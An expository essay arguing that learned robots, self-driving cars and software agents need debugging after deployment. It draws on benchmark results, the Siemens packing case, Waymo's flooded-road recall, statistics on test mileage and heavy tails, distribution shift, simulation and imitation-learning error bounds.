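# Why learning-based robots and agents need debugging after deployment

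## What debugging means for a learned system in an open environment

Debugging means finding out why a system misbehaves and changing it so that it stops. For most of the history of computing, programmers debugged code that they or their colleagues had written line by line. Many robots, self-driving cars and software agents now use functions that a computer has fitted to data, and they operate in kitchens, warehouses, streets and websites that their developers can't control or fully describe. This is the basis for the claim that debugging has to continue after deployment, when the system does real tasks among people or other systems outside its developer's control.

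*HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work alongside smart-home devices, tested Google's language model Gemma as the decision-maker for a simulated household robot, first in one house and then in ten more. In its main run, the model made no prohibited interventions. In the additional homes, it made them in 15 episodes (single runs of a task from start to finish). In seven of the eight homes that included one cooking task, it switched off a stove that a resident was using. Of the eleven tasks the model had passed in the first house, it failed nine in at least one of the others.

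The claim has a weak form, that some defects will come to light only in use, and a strong form, that debugging never ends because use keeps revealing defects for as long as the system runs. The stove example only partly supports the weak form. Researchers found that problem in simulation, before any resident owned the robot, by trying more homes, and they conclude that such models need testing in a large number of homes. That finding could just as well mean that developers should test in more homes before release, so the argument for the weak form also needs the premise that no developer tests in every home before release.

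*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) comes close to claiming that debugging never ends. It holds that everyday surroundings vary and change so much that a deployed robot will eventually meet situations in which it errs, however large or varied its training data. But this would be true even of a robot that errs once in ten years, and its owner might reasonably decide not to debug it.

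### Ordinary debugging, and the missing line of code

Suppose a warehouse program computes where a robot arm should grip a box, and a programmer typed "height" instead of "width". The arm drops a tall, narrow box. An engineer runs the program on the same measurements and gets the same bad grip. She steps through the code until she finds the wrong word, corrects it, and reruns the failed case along with earlier ones to check that the fix works and broke nothing else. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes much the same cycle of reproducing, locating, repairing and retesting for systems built with machine learning.

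Engineers who study dependability distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In this example, the fault is the swapped word, the error is the wrong grip point (a bad value inside the running program), and the failure is the dropped box, the event that people outside the program can see. A fault can exist for years without causing an error if every box happens to be a cube, and an error can occur without causing a failure if the gripper is strong enough to hold the box anyway. Usage varies, though. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), which follows an IEEE glossary, uses "bug" for the underlying deficiency and "fault" for its manifestation in running software. Two plainer terms are "defect" (or "bug"), for a lasting property that makes a system behave unacceptably in some situation, and "failure", for one event in which it does so.

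Tracing a failure back to the fault that caused it is much harder with a learned system. A learned policy is the trained function that turns what a robot or agent observes into what it does next. It can be written *a* = π_θ(*o*), where *o* is the observation (such as camera images and an instruction), *a* is the action, and θ is the set of numbers, often billions of them, fixed by training. The policy π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes an instruction such as "close the microwave", infers the next step in words, and then outputs motor commands for the robot's joints, all without a hand-written rule about microwaves.

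*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Siemens adapted π0.5 to a single job in a factory in Erlangen. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of such bags and tuck it into the free space in a cardboard package. The engineers trained the policy on 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of demonstrations, which they recorded by steering the arms by hand. In the final trials without any simplification, the bag's contents ended up on top of the product in 65% of the failed episodes, and the robot carried off several bags at once in 23% of them.

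The training program may have done its job perfectly, which is to adjust θ until the policy's motions resemble the demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a wrist camera with a blocked view, small parts hidden under the manual, and a cable hook that caught on the paper, none of which could be fixed by correcting a line of code. The team mostly repaired the system by adding data. Between rounds of training, they recorded 242 episodes of recovery from failed grasps, multiple bags and poor placements, and then trained again.

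*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) treats this as a general difference from ordinary software. Developers fix a machine-learning bug by retraining the model with additional data, and any one such bug has many similar ones near it. The repair therefore has to correct the policy's behaviour in similar cases too, not just its handling of one particular bag in one particular pile. Since retraining changes θ, it can also change what the policy does in cases it used to get right.

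Some learned systems are easier to inspect than this. Amazon's Robin arms, which lift packages one at a time from a jumbled pile on a stopped conveyor belt, use a small model that scores each possible grip. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) identified which of the model's inputs mattered most, including the height of the package and the number of active suction cups. They prefer a modular design partly because it makes debugging simpler. They still chose a learned model over hand-written rules, because such rules worked for the usual piles but failed in complicated ones, and adding a rule for every exception "quickly becomes intractable".

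### What counts as a defect

Zhang and colleagues define a machine-learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones. The imperfection may be in the data, the learning program, or the underlying software framework. This definition is a sensible starting point, but applying it depends almost entirely on what counts as "required", and there are at least three accounts of that.

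Under one definition, a bug is behavior that violates a written requirement. In the Siemens job, for example, nothing may stick up above the surface of the product, because the package has to close flat, and anyone can check this. But a specification covers only what its writer thought of, and the writer of a household robot's specification may well not have thought of the resident at the stove. Zhang and colleagues describe a related difficulty called the oracle problem. People build learning systems to answer questions they cannot already answer, so there is often no list of correct outputs to compare with.

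Another account defines a bug as behavior that departs from what the developer intended. It works well for cases that no one wrote down. *Body and Soul* (2026) includes an audit of the failures of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a learned policy, on a benchmark of household tasks. When asked to put a chicken drumstick in the freezer, the robot picked up a banana. This is a bug even if no document forbids it. However, intentions are private, and often the developer had no view about a situation until the failure occurred.

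In the remaining account, which is statistical, a system has a defect when it fails more often than some agreed limit. Zhu and colleagues used this standard when they required at least 70% success before each new round of data collection. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) also treats failure statistically. It reports a 20% lower rate of failed picks over more than 2 million picks, a result that doesn't require explaining any single pick. Some failures are hard to understand in other terms. In the Xiaomi audit, a pitcher that the robot had put into a cabinet tipped over and fell out, yet the policy completed that same task in 11 of 15 trials.

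Rates have their own difficulties. Fifteen trials are very few: the usual 95% interval around 11 out of 15 runs from about 48% to 89%, so nobody could say whether this policy meets a 70% limit. A rate also belongs to a system in its surroundings and never to the system alone. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of runs in which situation *s* comes up, and *f*(*s*) the share of those runs that fail. The overall failure rate is then

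*F* = Σ *p*(*s*) · *f*(*s*), summed over all situations.

Moving the robot changes *p* and therefore *F*, even though θ stays the same. In the additional homes of *HomeLoop*, Gemma completed 73 of 174 home-task combinations, compared with the 105 expected from its results on the same tasks in the first home.

Much of the disagreement about the strong form comes from this choice of definition. If a defect is a rate above a limit, debugging can end once *F* drops below the limit and stays there. If a defect is any departure from what the developer intended, debugging can end only when no unintended behaviour remains in any situation, which no one could establish for a robot in a home. If a defect is a failure to meet written requirements, debugging ends when the system meets them all and starts again whenever someone adds one.

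### Open environments, and attempts to close them

An environment is open when nobody can list its possible situations in advance, and when it may change or react to the system. Chess is closed because its rules generate every possible position, even though there are far too many to check one by one. A caged welding arm also works in a closed environment, because the cage keeps people away and the part arrives in the same place every time. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the open world as conditions that engineers cannot control or foresee, and gives home robots and self-driving cars as examples.

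Warehouses are partly open environments. The building belongs to the operator, but the goods can be almost anything. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar et al., 2025) describes the "open set" of items that suction grippers handle at Amazon, including plush toys that give way, transparent containers, round detergent bottles, unexpectedly heavy boxes, and books that a bad pick can damage.

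Engineers can close part of an environment by adding physical structures. The Siemens team installed light panels to keep the lighting constant and fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place. When BMW tried Figure's humanoid robots at its Spartanburg plant, it added safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Many of the Siemens failures came from what the team had left open, namely how the bags overlapped in the pile and where the parts lay inside them.

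They can also close it by rule. The operational design domain, a term from the self-driving industry, is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, certain weather and speeds up to a limit. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures and then flies at night. A rule against night flights avoids this problem by giving up night deliveries, which is often a good solution.

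The rule cannot list everything that might happen inside the domain. A car limited to dry city streets by day, below 35 miles an hour, may still meet a mattress on the road, and rain may start halfway through a trip. *HomeLoop* offers a small test of the idea. It first excluded every combination of home and task that lacked a required item or was beyond the robot's reach or carrying capacity, which left about two thirds. For the trial of Gemma, it kept only those that a scripted agent had completed. All of Gemma's failures in that trial, including the one with the stove, therefore happened inside a domain where the task was known to be feasible.

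An operational design domain is best seen as a list of assumptions that an operator can enforce. Enforcing them makes the environment smaller and more regular, but the environment is still open, and the assumptions don't by themselves make safety provable. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety guarantees virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned parts.

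### Three hard cases

The first case is a rare error by a system that does better than people on average. The Robin arms handled up to 5 million packages a day when Li and colleagues evaluated them in 2023. If the arms always dropped a kind of package that turns up once in 100,000, this would add only a thousandth of a percentage point to *F*, but it would mean up to 50 dropped packages a day. The stakes are higher with cars. A robotaxi fleet could have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and still drive past stopped school buses, as Waymo's cars did. The comparison with the average driver helps decide whether the fleet should be on the road at all, but not whether to fix how it responds to school buses.

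So the right test for repair seems to be the failure rate within a situation, *f*(*s*), not the overall rate, *F*. The situation *s* has to be one that someone can describe beforehand and that will come up again. Otherwise every failure would count as a defect, because *f*(*s*) is 1 for any failure described narrowly enough (this box, at this angle, on this day). If the errors are scattered over situations with nothing in common, there is no particular defect to locate, and only *F* can be debated.

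The public may also reject behaviour that the developer chose. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose driver-assistance software rolled slowly through all-way stops. The company had designed the software to do that, but it violated the traffic code, which is a written requirement. In other cases there may be no such rule. Market Business News reports that the firm 1X will let buyers of its home robot schedule supervision by a remote expert for unfamiliar tasks. If an owner's neighbours objected to a stranger seeing them through the robot's cameras, and no rule forbade it, the system would still match its specification and its makers' wishes, and its failure rate would be irrelevant. "Bug" is probably the wrong word for this, because the dispute is over what the robot is for. An engineer cannot settle that by retraining, although once it is settled, the remedy may be the same kind of update.

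A fault in the ordinary code around a sound model is easier to debug than a fault in the model. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* distinguishes tests of the model alone, of its connection with other components, and of the whole system. A model can pass its own tests even though the whole system fails. The Siemens team found that the method for feeding the policy's motions to the arms in real time was critical to smooth and accurate movement. With a slow control program, the arms would move badly even if the policy were good, and spending money on more training data would not help. By all three definitions, the defect here is in the system and not in the model. The engineer can reproduce, locate, repair and retest it as she would any other software bug, provided she thinks to check the surrounding code.

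### Maintenance, continual learning and security patching

Robots also break. In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), who worked on robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals, stress that such machines combine mechanical, electronic and software parts, all of which fail. One of their diagnostic rules infers a broken motor from start-up errors together with a wheel that spins freely. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) simulates home robots whose sensors degrade or whose hardware suddenly shuts down. Fixing such faults is maintenance, which restores a machine to its original state, whereas debugging changes that original state. Walmart seems to need both. In *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities*, Tangermann (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's small warehouse robots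 often break down and also cannot remove large, heavy items such as bags of dog food. A spare part will fix a breakdown, but even a new robot can't remove the heavy items.

Sinha and colleagues note that slowly degrading actuators can make a drone's learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate. The model stays the same, but the way the drone moves changes. This is a case of distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. Either replacing the actuators or retraining the model might be the right fix.

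In continual learning, a system keeps adjusting θ from new experience, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Debugging starts from a failure and includes a search for its cause. The distinction is less clear in practice. The start-up Ultra runs order-packing robots in warehouses on Physical Intelligence's models, and Physical Intelligence (2026) published a claim of 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. When the model has trouble, people step in, and their interventions become data for the next version. This is something like debugging without the search for a cause. When a robot updates itself on the spot, the rest of the debugging cycle is also harder, because the version that failed may be gone by the next day, and engineers need a saved copy to reproduce the failure.

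Security patching closes holes that an attacker could use. Many of these holes are defects by any definition, and the patch may go out in the same update as other repairs. In a software agent, the hole may be in the learned policy, as when the agent obeys an instruction that a stranger has planted on a web page. Security differs from other repairs because an attacker can change *p*(*s*). A developer may decide to leave a problem unfixed if the situation that triggers it comes up once in a million runs of ordinary use, but an attacker who has found that situation can bring it about on every run.

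## Why tests before release miss inputs that occur in use

The case for debugging after deployment starts from the premise that no developer can feasibly test every situation that matters. Part of the support for this premise is statistical and applies to any machine that rarely fails. The rest depends on how many kinds of rare event occur in the world, which is harder to establish.

### How little a clean record proves

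Suppose a robot completes *n* test runs without a failure. Assume that every run has the same probability *F* of failing, and that the runs are independent, so that one result has no influence on another. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A high *F* makes a clean record unlikely, and statisticians usually rule out any *F* that would make it less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

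(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* · ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so *F* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If a packing robot fills 300 boxes without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or one box in a hundred. Its true rate may be much lower, but 300 boxes are too few to show that.

By the same rule, a developer needs about 3/*F* runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below *F*, so a limit of one failure in 1,000 boxes takes about 3,000 boxes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to road deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death,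 which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of running day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

More common events need far less test driving. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. To show that its vehicles do at least as well, a developer would need roughly 1.6 million miles without a crash and 4 million without an injury. Kalra and Paddock accept that a developer could demonstrate acceptable rates of both by driving. The premise that tests before release miss what occurs in use therefore holds only for failures that are both rare and serious enough to matter. A week of trials will reveal that a household robot drops one cup in fifty, but not that it scalds somebody once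 in ten million tasks.

A fleet of more than a hundred cars could cover the 8.8 billion miles sooner. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list thread among safety engineers, pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would take 14 years. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) makes a similar calculation for New York's 13,437 taxis, which drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A test three times that long would take about 400 million miles, which the taxis cover in roughly five months. Both calculations are correct, but a fleet of that size, carrying passengers every day, is a deployed fleet, so whatever it reveals comes to light after release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it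 may be impossible to gauge the safety of such cars accurately until a great many are on the road.

A better reply is that developers know more about a car than its mileage. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends RAND's conclusion where accident-free miles are the only evidence, but adds that nobody would build a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how that confidence changes the number of miles needed. Their example is an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is odds of 9 to 1. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, which is odds of 19 to 1, so the accident-free miles only have to slightly more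 than double the odds. In the least favourable case that fits the assessor's belief, this takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

The 90% confidence would have to come from a source such as simulation or proofs about simple safety subsystems, and if it is misplaced, so is the conclusion. Confidence also doesn't transfer well from one city to another. In another of their calculations, a car has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to start in a second. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million more clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. New software raises the same problem, and Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update, perhaps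 weekly, could invalidate the earlier experience.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers programs for jobs like controlling aircraft. A typical target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures. A program that met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing once. Testing ten thousand copies side by side would still take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

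Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers would reach the aircraft target sooner by repairing each bug as it appeared. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended that trend to the aircraft target and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

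Their figures allow an exception for programs that receive few inputs. If a program receives only one input a day in service, and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. Flight controllers receive ten or more inputs a second, and robots receive them at a similar rate. A software agent that handles a few requests a day is closer to the exception if its developer can replay realistic requests quickly and tell right answers from wrong ones.

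Besides testing an ordinary program, engineers can read it, compare it with its requirements, and argue from its design that certain failures cannot happen. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, points out that a learned component has no written requirements to check and offers little insight into its design. Engineers therefore have to rely more on tests for learned components.

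### The heavy tail

The rule of three limits what a developer can prove about a system, so a car might be very safe without anyone being able to show it. Koopman's heavy-tail argument is instead about whether testing and repair can make the car safe.

A car might mishandle 10,000 kinds of event, such as a mattress on the road or a person in a dinosaur costume. If each kind occurs on average once per 100 million miles, together they cause one failure every 10,000 miles. In 10 million test miles, each kind is expected to occur 0.1 times, so the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The tests would therefore reveal roughly 950 kinds. Even if engineers repaired all of these perfectly, more than 9,000 would remain, and the car would fail once every 11,050 miles instead of once every 10,000. Finding 90% of the kinds would take about 230 million test miles.

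Koopman compares two cars that have the same failure rate before testing, one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion test miles show each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion test miles reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

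Whether rare driving situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution is an empirical question. Koopman left it open in 2018, when he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing each failure. Koopman was more confident by 2026, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases and that the industry has effectively conceded the point by relying on remote assistants. That reliance is suggestive, but companies might also employ remote assistants because they are cheaper than finishing the engineering.

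The assumption that every kind of event is equally rare is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that half the risk comes from 100 fairly common kinds of event, each occurring once per 2 million miles, and half from 10,000 rare kinds, each occurring once per 200 million miles. Ten million test miles then reveal nearly all the common kinds and about 5% of the rare ones, and fixing these cuts the risk by 52%. The next ten million miles remove only 5 or 6% of the remaining risk. A developer would see rapid progress followed by a plateau, and would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

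### Shifts in the data, and rare inputs without a shift

Some test results mislead because conditions in use differ from those in the tests. Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and *y* the correct answer for it, such as "pedestrian". The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each pair occurs. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and use. Sinha and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift.

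In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*), the correct answer for a given input, stays the same. One example is the delivery drone that learned from daytime pictures and flies at night. A subtler example is a robot arm that has learned to recognise cookware partly by the kitchen behind it. The arm may not recognise a pan left on a sofa, even though the correct answer is still "pan".

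In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues' example is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country where pedestrians look the same but are more common. A blurred upright shape might be four times as likely to appear in an image of a pedestrian as in an image of something else. If one in ten candidate shapes in the training data was a pedestrian, the detector should give this shape a 31% chance of being one. If three in ten are pedestrians in the new country, it should give the shape a 63% chance. A detector that still outputs 31% will miss people it should stop for.

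Concept shift changes *p*(*y* | *x*) itself. The drone's worn actuators are an example, because the same motor command now produces a different motion. Similarly, if a warehouse decides to send dented boxes to a different belt, the correct action for the same camera image changes. No test before release, however large, could have caught this, because the robot's action was still correct then. Covariate shift is less of an obstacle in principle, because a developer who thinks of night flights can test them before release.

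Sinha and colleagues also point out that a model can fail on rare inputs even when training and use have exactly the same distribution, because a finite set of training data contains few or no examples of them. The Siemens engineers recorded 2,535 demonstrations of their packing task. Even if those were a fair sample of the robot's work, there was a 28% chance that they would include no example of a situation that occurs once in 2,000 episodes. Koopman compares this to learning the odds of a lottery from a million tickets, which will almost certainly not include a jackpot. His driving example is a road that is slippery on a dry day because somebody has spilled oil or sand.

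Rare inputs can look ordinary. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and the car should stop, wait for any pedestrian to cross, and go. In another, a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign around. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may lack this arrangement of them. Twenty features that are each present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, so a training set can include every feature without including every combination.

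### A flooded road in April 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It recognized that it might be unable to cross the water, but it only slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its formal notice of the safety defect and remedy to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which published the report. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo said that on higher-speed roads, these vehicles may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. A car that enters the water could lose control.

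Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The restriction was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the report in May. NHTSA told the company in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

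The car detected the water but responded to it incorrectly, so it would have passed a test of detection alone. The field for the cause is blank in the filing. The training data may have contained too few floods, or Waymo may have chosen a poor rule for responding to them.

The recall shows that a defect involving a foreseeable hazard got through one company's process and reached the road. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) listed flooding among the events that can affect many vehicles in a fleet at once. The recall does not show that testing could never have found the defect. It also illustrates a weakness in counting miles. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but a storm can expose a hundred cars to flooded roads on the same afternoon, after millions of miles in which none of them encountered one.

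### Simulation

With a simulator, a developer can produce a rare situation *s* on demand and measure its failure rate, *f*(*s*), directly, rather than wait for it to come up by chance in road testing. If the developer in the heavy-tail example had a list of the 10,000 kinds of event, simulating each one 100 times would take a million runs and would probably reveal most of the defects.

Testers can also search for failures that they haven't listed. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that uses a surrogate, a statistical approximation of the system that takes little compute, to predict where small changes in conditions turn a safe outcome into a failure. Testers then concentrate their runs near that boundary, which finds the dangerous region much faster than random sampling. DNV sells assurance services, so it has an interest in this conclusion,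 but the reasoning is sound. The stove failure in *HomeLoop* was also found in simulation.

A simulator may not match reality. To simulate a Siemens robot, engineers would need a good model of how thin plastic bags fold, stick together and reflect light, and of how a cable hook catches on paper. They can compare the simulator with real trials, but if they have only established that it correctly predicts success or failure in 999 cases out of 1,000, the robot could pass every simulated test and still fail once in every 1,000 real runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing a complete system may be feasible where developers can provide a realistic simulation "with high confidence", but treats self-driving cars as a harder case because they constantly interact with varied surroundings.

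Developers also have to know what to simulate. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) recounts how a self-driving test vehicle encountered kangaroos in Australia. Its method of estimating distance assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground, which is false when a kangaroo hops. A billion simulated miles without a kangaroo would never have exposed the mistake. A large number of simulated miles therefore provides little assurance by itself. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, six years before the flooded-road recall.

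Simulation is easier to defend for cars, because people already drive almost everywhere a robotaxi might go. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that much of the necessary data can come from ordinary vehicles. A million cars with cameras, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover 10 billion miles and record every kind of event in the heavy-tail example about 100 times a year. This considerably weakens the claim that rare road events are out of reach before release. The developer would still have to find the odd events in the footage, which would ideally be recorded with the same sensors as the robotaxi's. The footage would also show how people reacted to a human driver, not to a robot. This defense is weaker for household robots, since nobody has comparable recordings of ordinary life in a million kitchens, and many residents would refuse to supply them.

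Even advocates of simulation usually don't rely on it alone. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* recommends testing on the road with safety drivers while simulating a million situations and every variation anyone can think of. The company then releases the car to customers and tracks it carefully. If accidents rise, it fixes the problems and limits where the cars operate. This plan in effect rejects RAND's mileage figure but still includes debugging after deployment.

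### Narrow domains and mathematical proof

A developer can also reduce the number of situations a robot encounters. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* gives the example of a slow shuttle that runs along a single road between two places. Few unexpected things can happen there, and they pose little risk at that speed. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar result for farm and industrial vehicles in restricted environments. If one failure per 1,000 miles is acceptable and the assessor has good reason to be confident before testing, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough. Even RAND's method requires only two or three times as many. A few weeks of trials before release might be enough for such a machine.

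Restricting the conditions in which a machine operates also reduces the work it can do. A robotaxi company can't run its business on one road, and a household robot that works only in an empty kitchen is of little use to a family. Commercial pressure also pushes companies to expand to more cities and tasks, and each expansion brings new situations. Waymo's interim remedy removed flood-prone conditions from the operational design domain, but the company made this change only after a car had reached floodwater.

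Formal verification is meant to avoid the need to sample inputs. Engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the program has it for every input that satisfies certain assumptions, whether the input is rare or common. *Design for Validation*, by the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler, argues that life-critical systems need such proofs, and that the proofs are tractable only if engineers design the system with them in mind from the start. A policy with billions of fitted numbers is very far from such a design, so by this argument it would be intractable to verify formally.

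The usual workaround is to leave the policy unproved and pair it with a simpler program. Koopman calls the pair a doer and a checker. The learned doer chooses the actions, and a conventional checker intervenes if an action would take the vehicle outside the region engineers have defined as safe. Only the checker needs the rigorous treatment. Zhao and colleagues mention such subsystems, which might do no more than bring a vehicle to a safe stop, as a possible basis for the prior confidence that cuts 275 million miles to 69 million. This is probably the best argument that developers can settle some important questions before release.

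A proof about the checker covers only the property someone specified, under the assumptions they made. In the flood, the car had detected the water, so a checker with the rule "stop before a lane that may be impassable" might well have prevented the failure. But someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand and set the depth at which water counts as impassable. A rule for the stove would need a definition of when a resident is using it, and the robot would need a way to tell. Koopman, Kane and Black raise the general worry that the assumptions behind a proof may be vulnerable to unforeseen cases. For a checker that relies on a camera to measure depth, an error in the measurement can lead to a wrong decision.

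### Models that generalise

The heavy-tail example assumes that each of the 10,000 kinds of event needs its own repair. But a person who has once steered round a mattress will also manage to steer round a sofa. Suppose a learned policy generalizes in a similar way, so that the kinds fall into 100 families of 100, and repairing the policy for one member of a family repairs it for the rest. Each family would then occur once per million miles. Ten million test miles would include each family about ten times, and the chance of missing any particular family would be less than one in 20,000. The developer could fix practically everything before release, even though strange events would be just as common as before.

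Much therefore depends on how well policies generalise, and there are reasons for optimism. Sinha and colleagues report that performance in unfamiliar conditions often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied data and build in domain knowledge. For this reason, they consider models pretrained on huge text collections promising, although connecting knowledge from text with what a robot's sensors measure remains hard.

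In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, so any success there could not come from having memorised them. The 2026 results are mixed. The company claims 96.4% autonomy for order packing, but this is its own figure and covers only one kind of work. Gemma did much worse in *HomeLoop*'s additional homes than in the first, and the Siemens team had to train π0.5 further for a single job.

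These results also measure average success, while the heavy-tail argument is about the cases that still fail. A model that generalises across ordinary kitchens may still mishandle unusual ones, and its errors may not fall into a few types. The rule of three also applies to trials in new homes, counting homes instead of miles. A robot that worked safely in all of 30 unfamiliar homes could still have a serious problem in up to one home in ten, or 1,000 households for a company with 10,000 customers.

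## How a system's actions and other people's reactions change its inputs

The second premise in the argument for debugging after deployment is that a system's inputs depend partly on what the system does and on how people react to it. For example, a robot that turns left sees whatever is on the left. When a system's actions affect its later inputs, engineers call the arrangement a closed loop. A program that labels holiday photographs doesn't operate in a closed loop, because its label for one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

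A fixed test set is a list of inputs recorded beforehand, usually with the right answer to each. This works well for photographs, but a robot's recordings reflect the choices of whoever drove the car or steered the arm. If careful drivers made the recordings, hardly any image shows the road from half a metre outside the lane, so a policy could score 99% on them and still be unable to get back into its lane.

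The closed loop also reduces how much evidence a long trial provides. Sinha and colleagues point out that the inputs within an episode are not independent. Under the rule of three, ten episodes of 1,000 steps each therefore count as closer to ten trials than to 10,000.

### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the policy only to recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this method's errors can compound, making the loss grow with the square of the episode's length.

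Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the states that the expert visits. An episode lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would have been, so ε describes its behaviour, and the chance that it makes a first mistake at some point in the episode is at most ε*T*. After that mistake it may be in a state that no demonstration contains. There ε is no guide, and in the worst case the learner does everything wrong until the episode ends, which costs at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives

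*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + ε*T*²,

where *J*(π) is the learner's expected total cost and *J*(π\*) is the expert's.

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra term is 100. An episode can't have more than 100 bad steps, so the bound rules nothing out in this case. For a robot that never recovers from a mistake, the chance of having gone wrong by step *t* is exactly 1 − 0.99^*t*, which adds up to about 37 bad steps over the episode. A robot with the same 1% error rate on the expert's recordings that recovered immediately from each mistake would average ε*T* = 1 bad step.

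The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. With ε = 0.001, the robot that never recovers has about 4.9 bad steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

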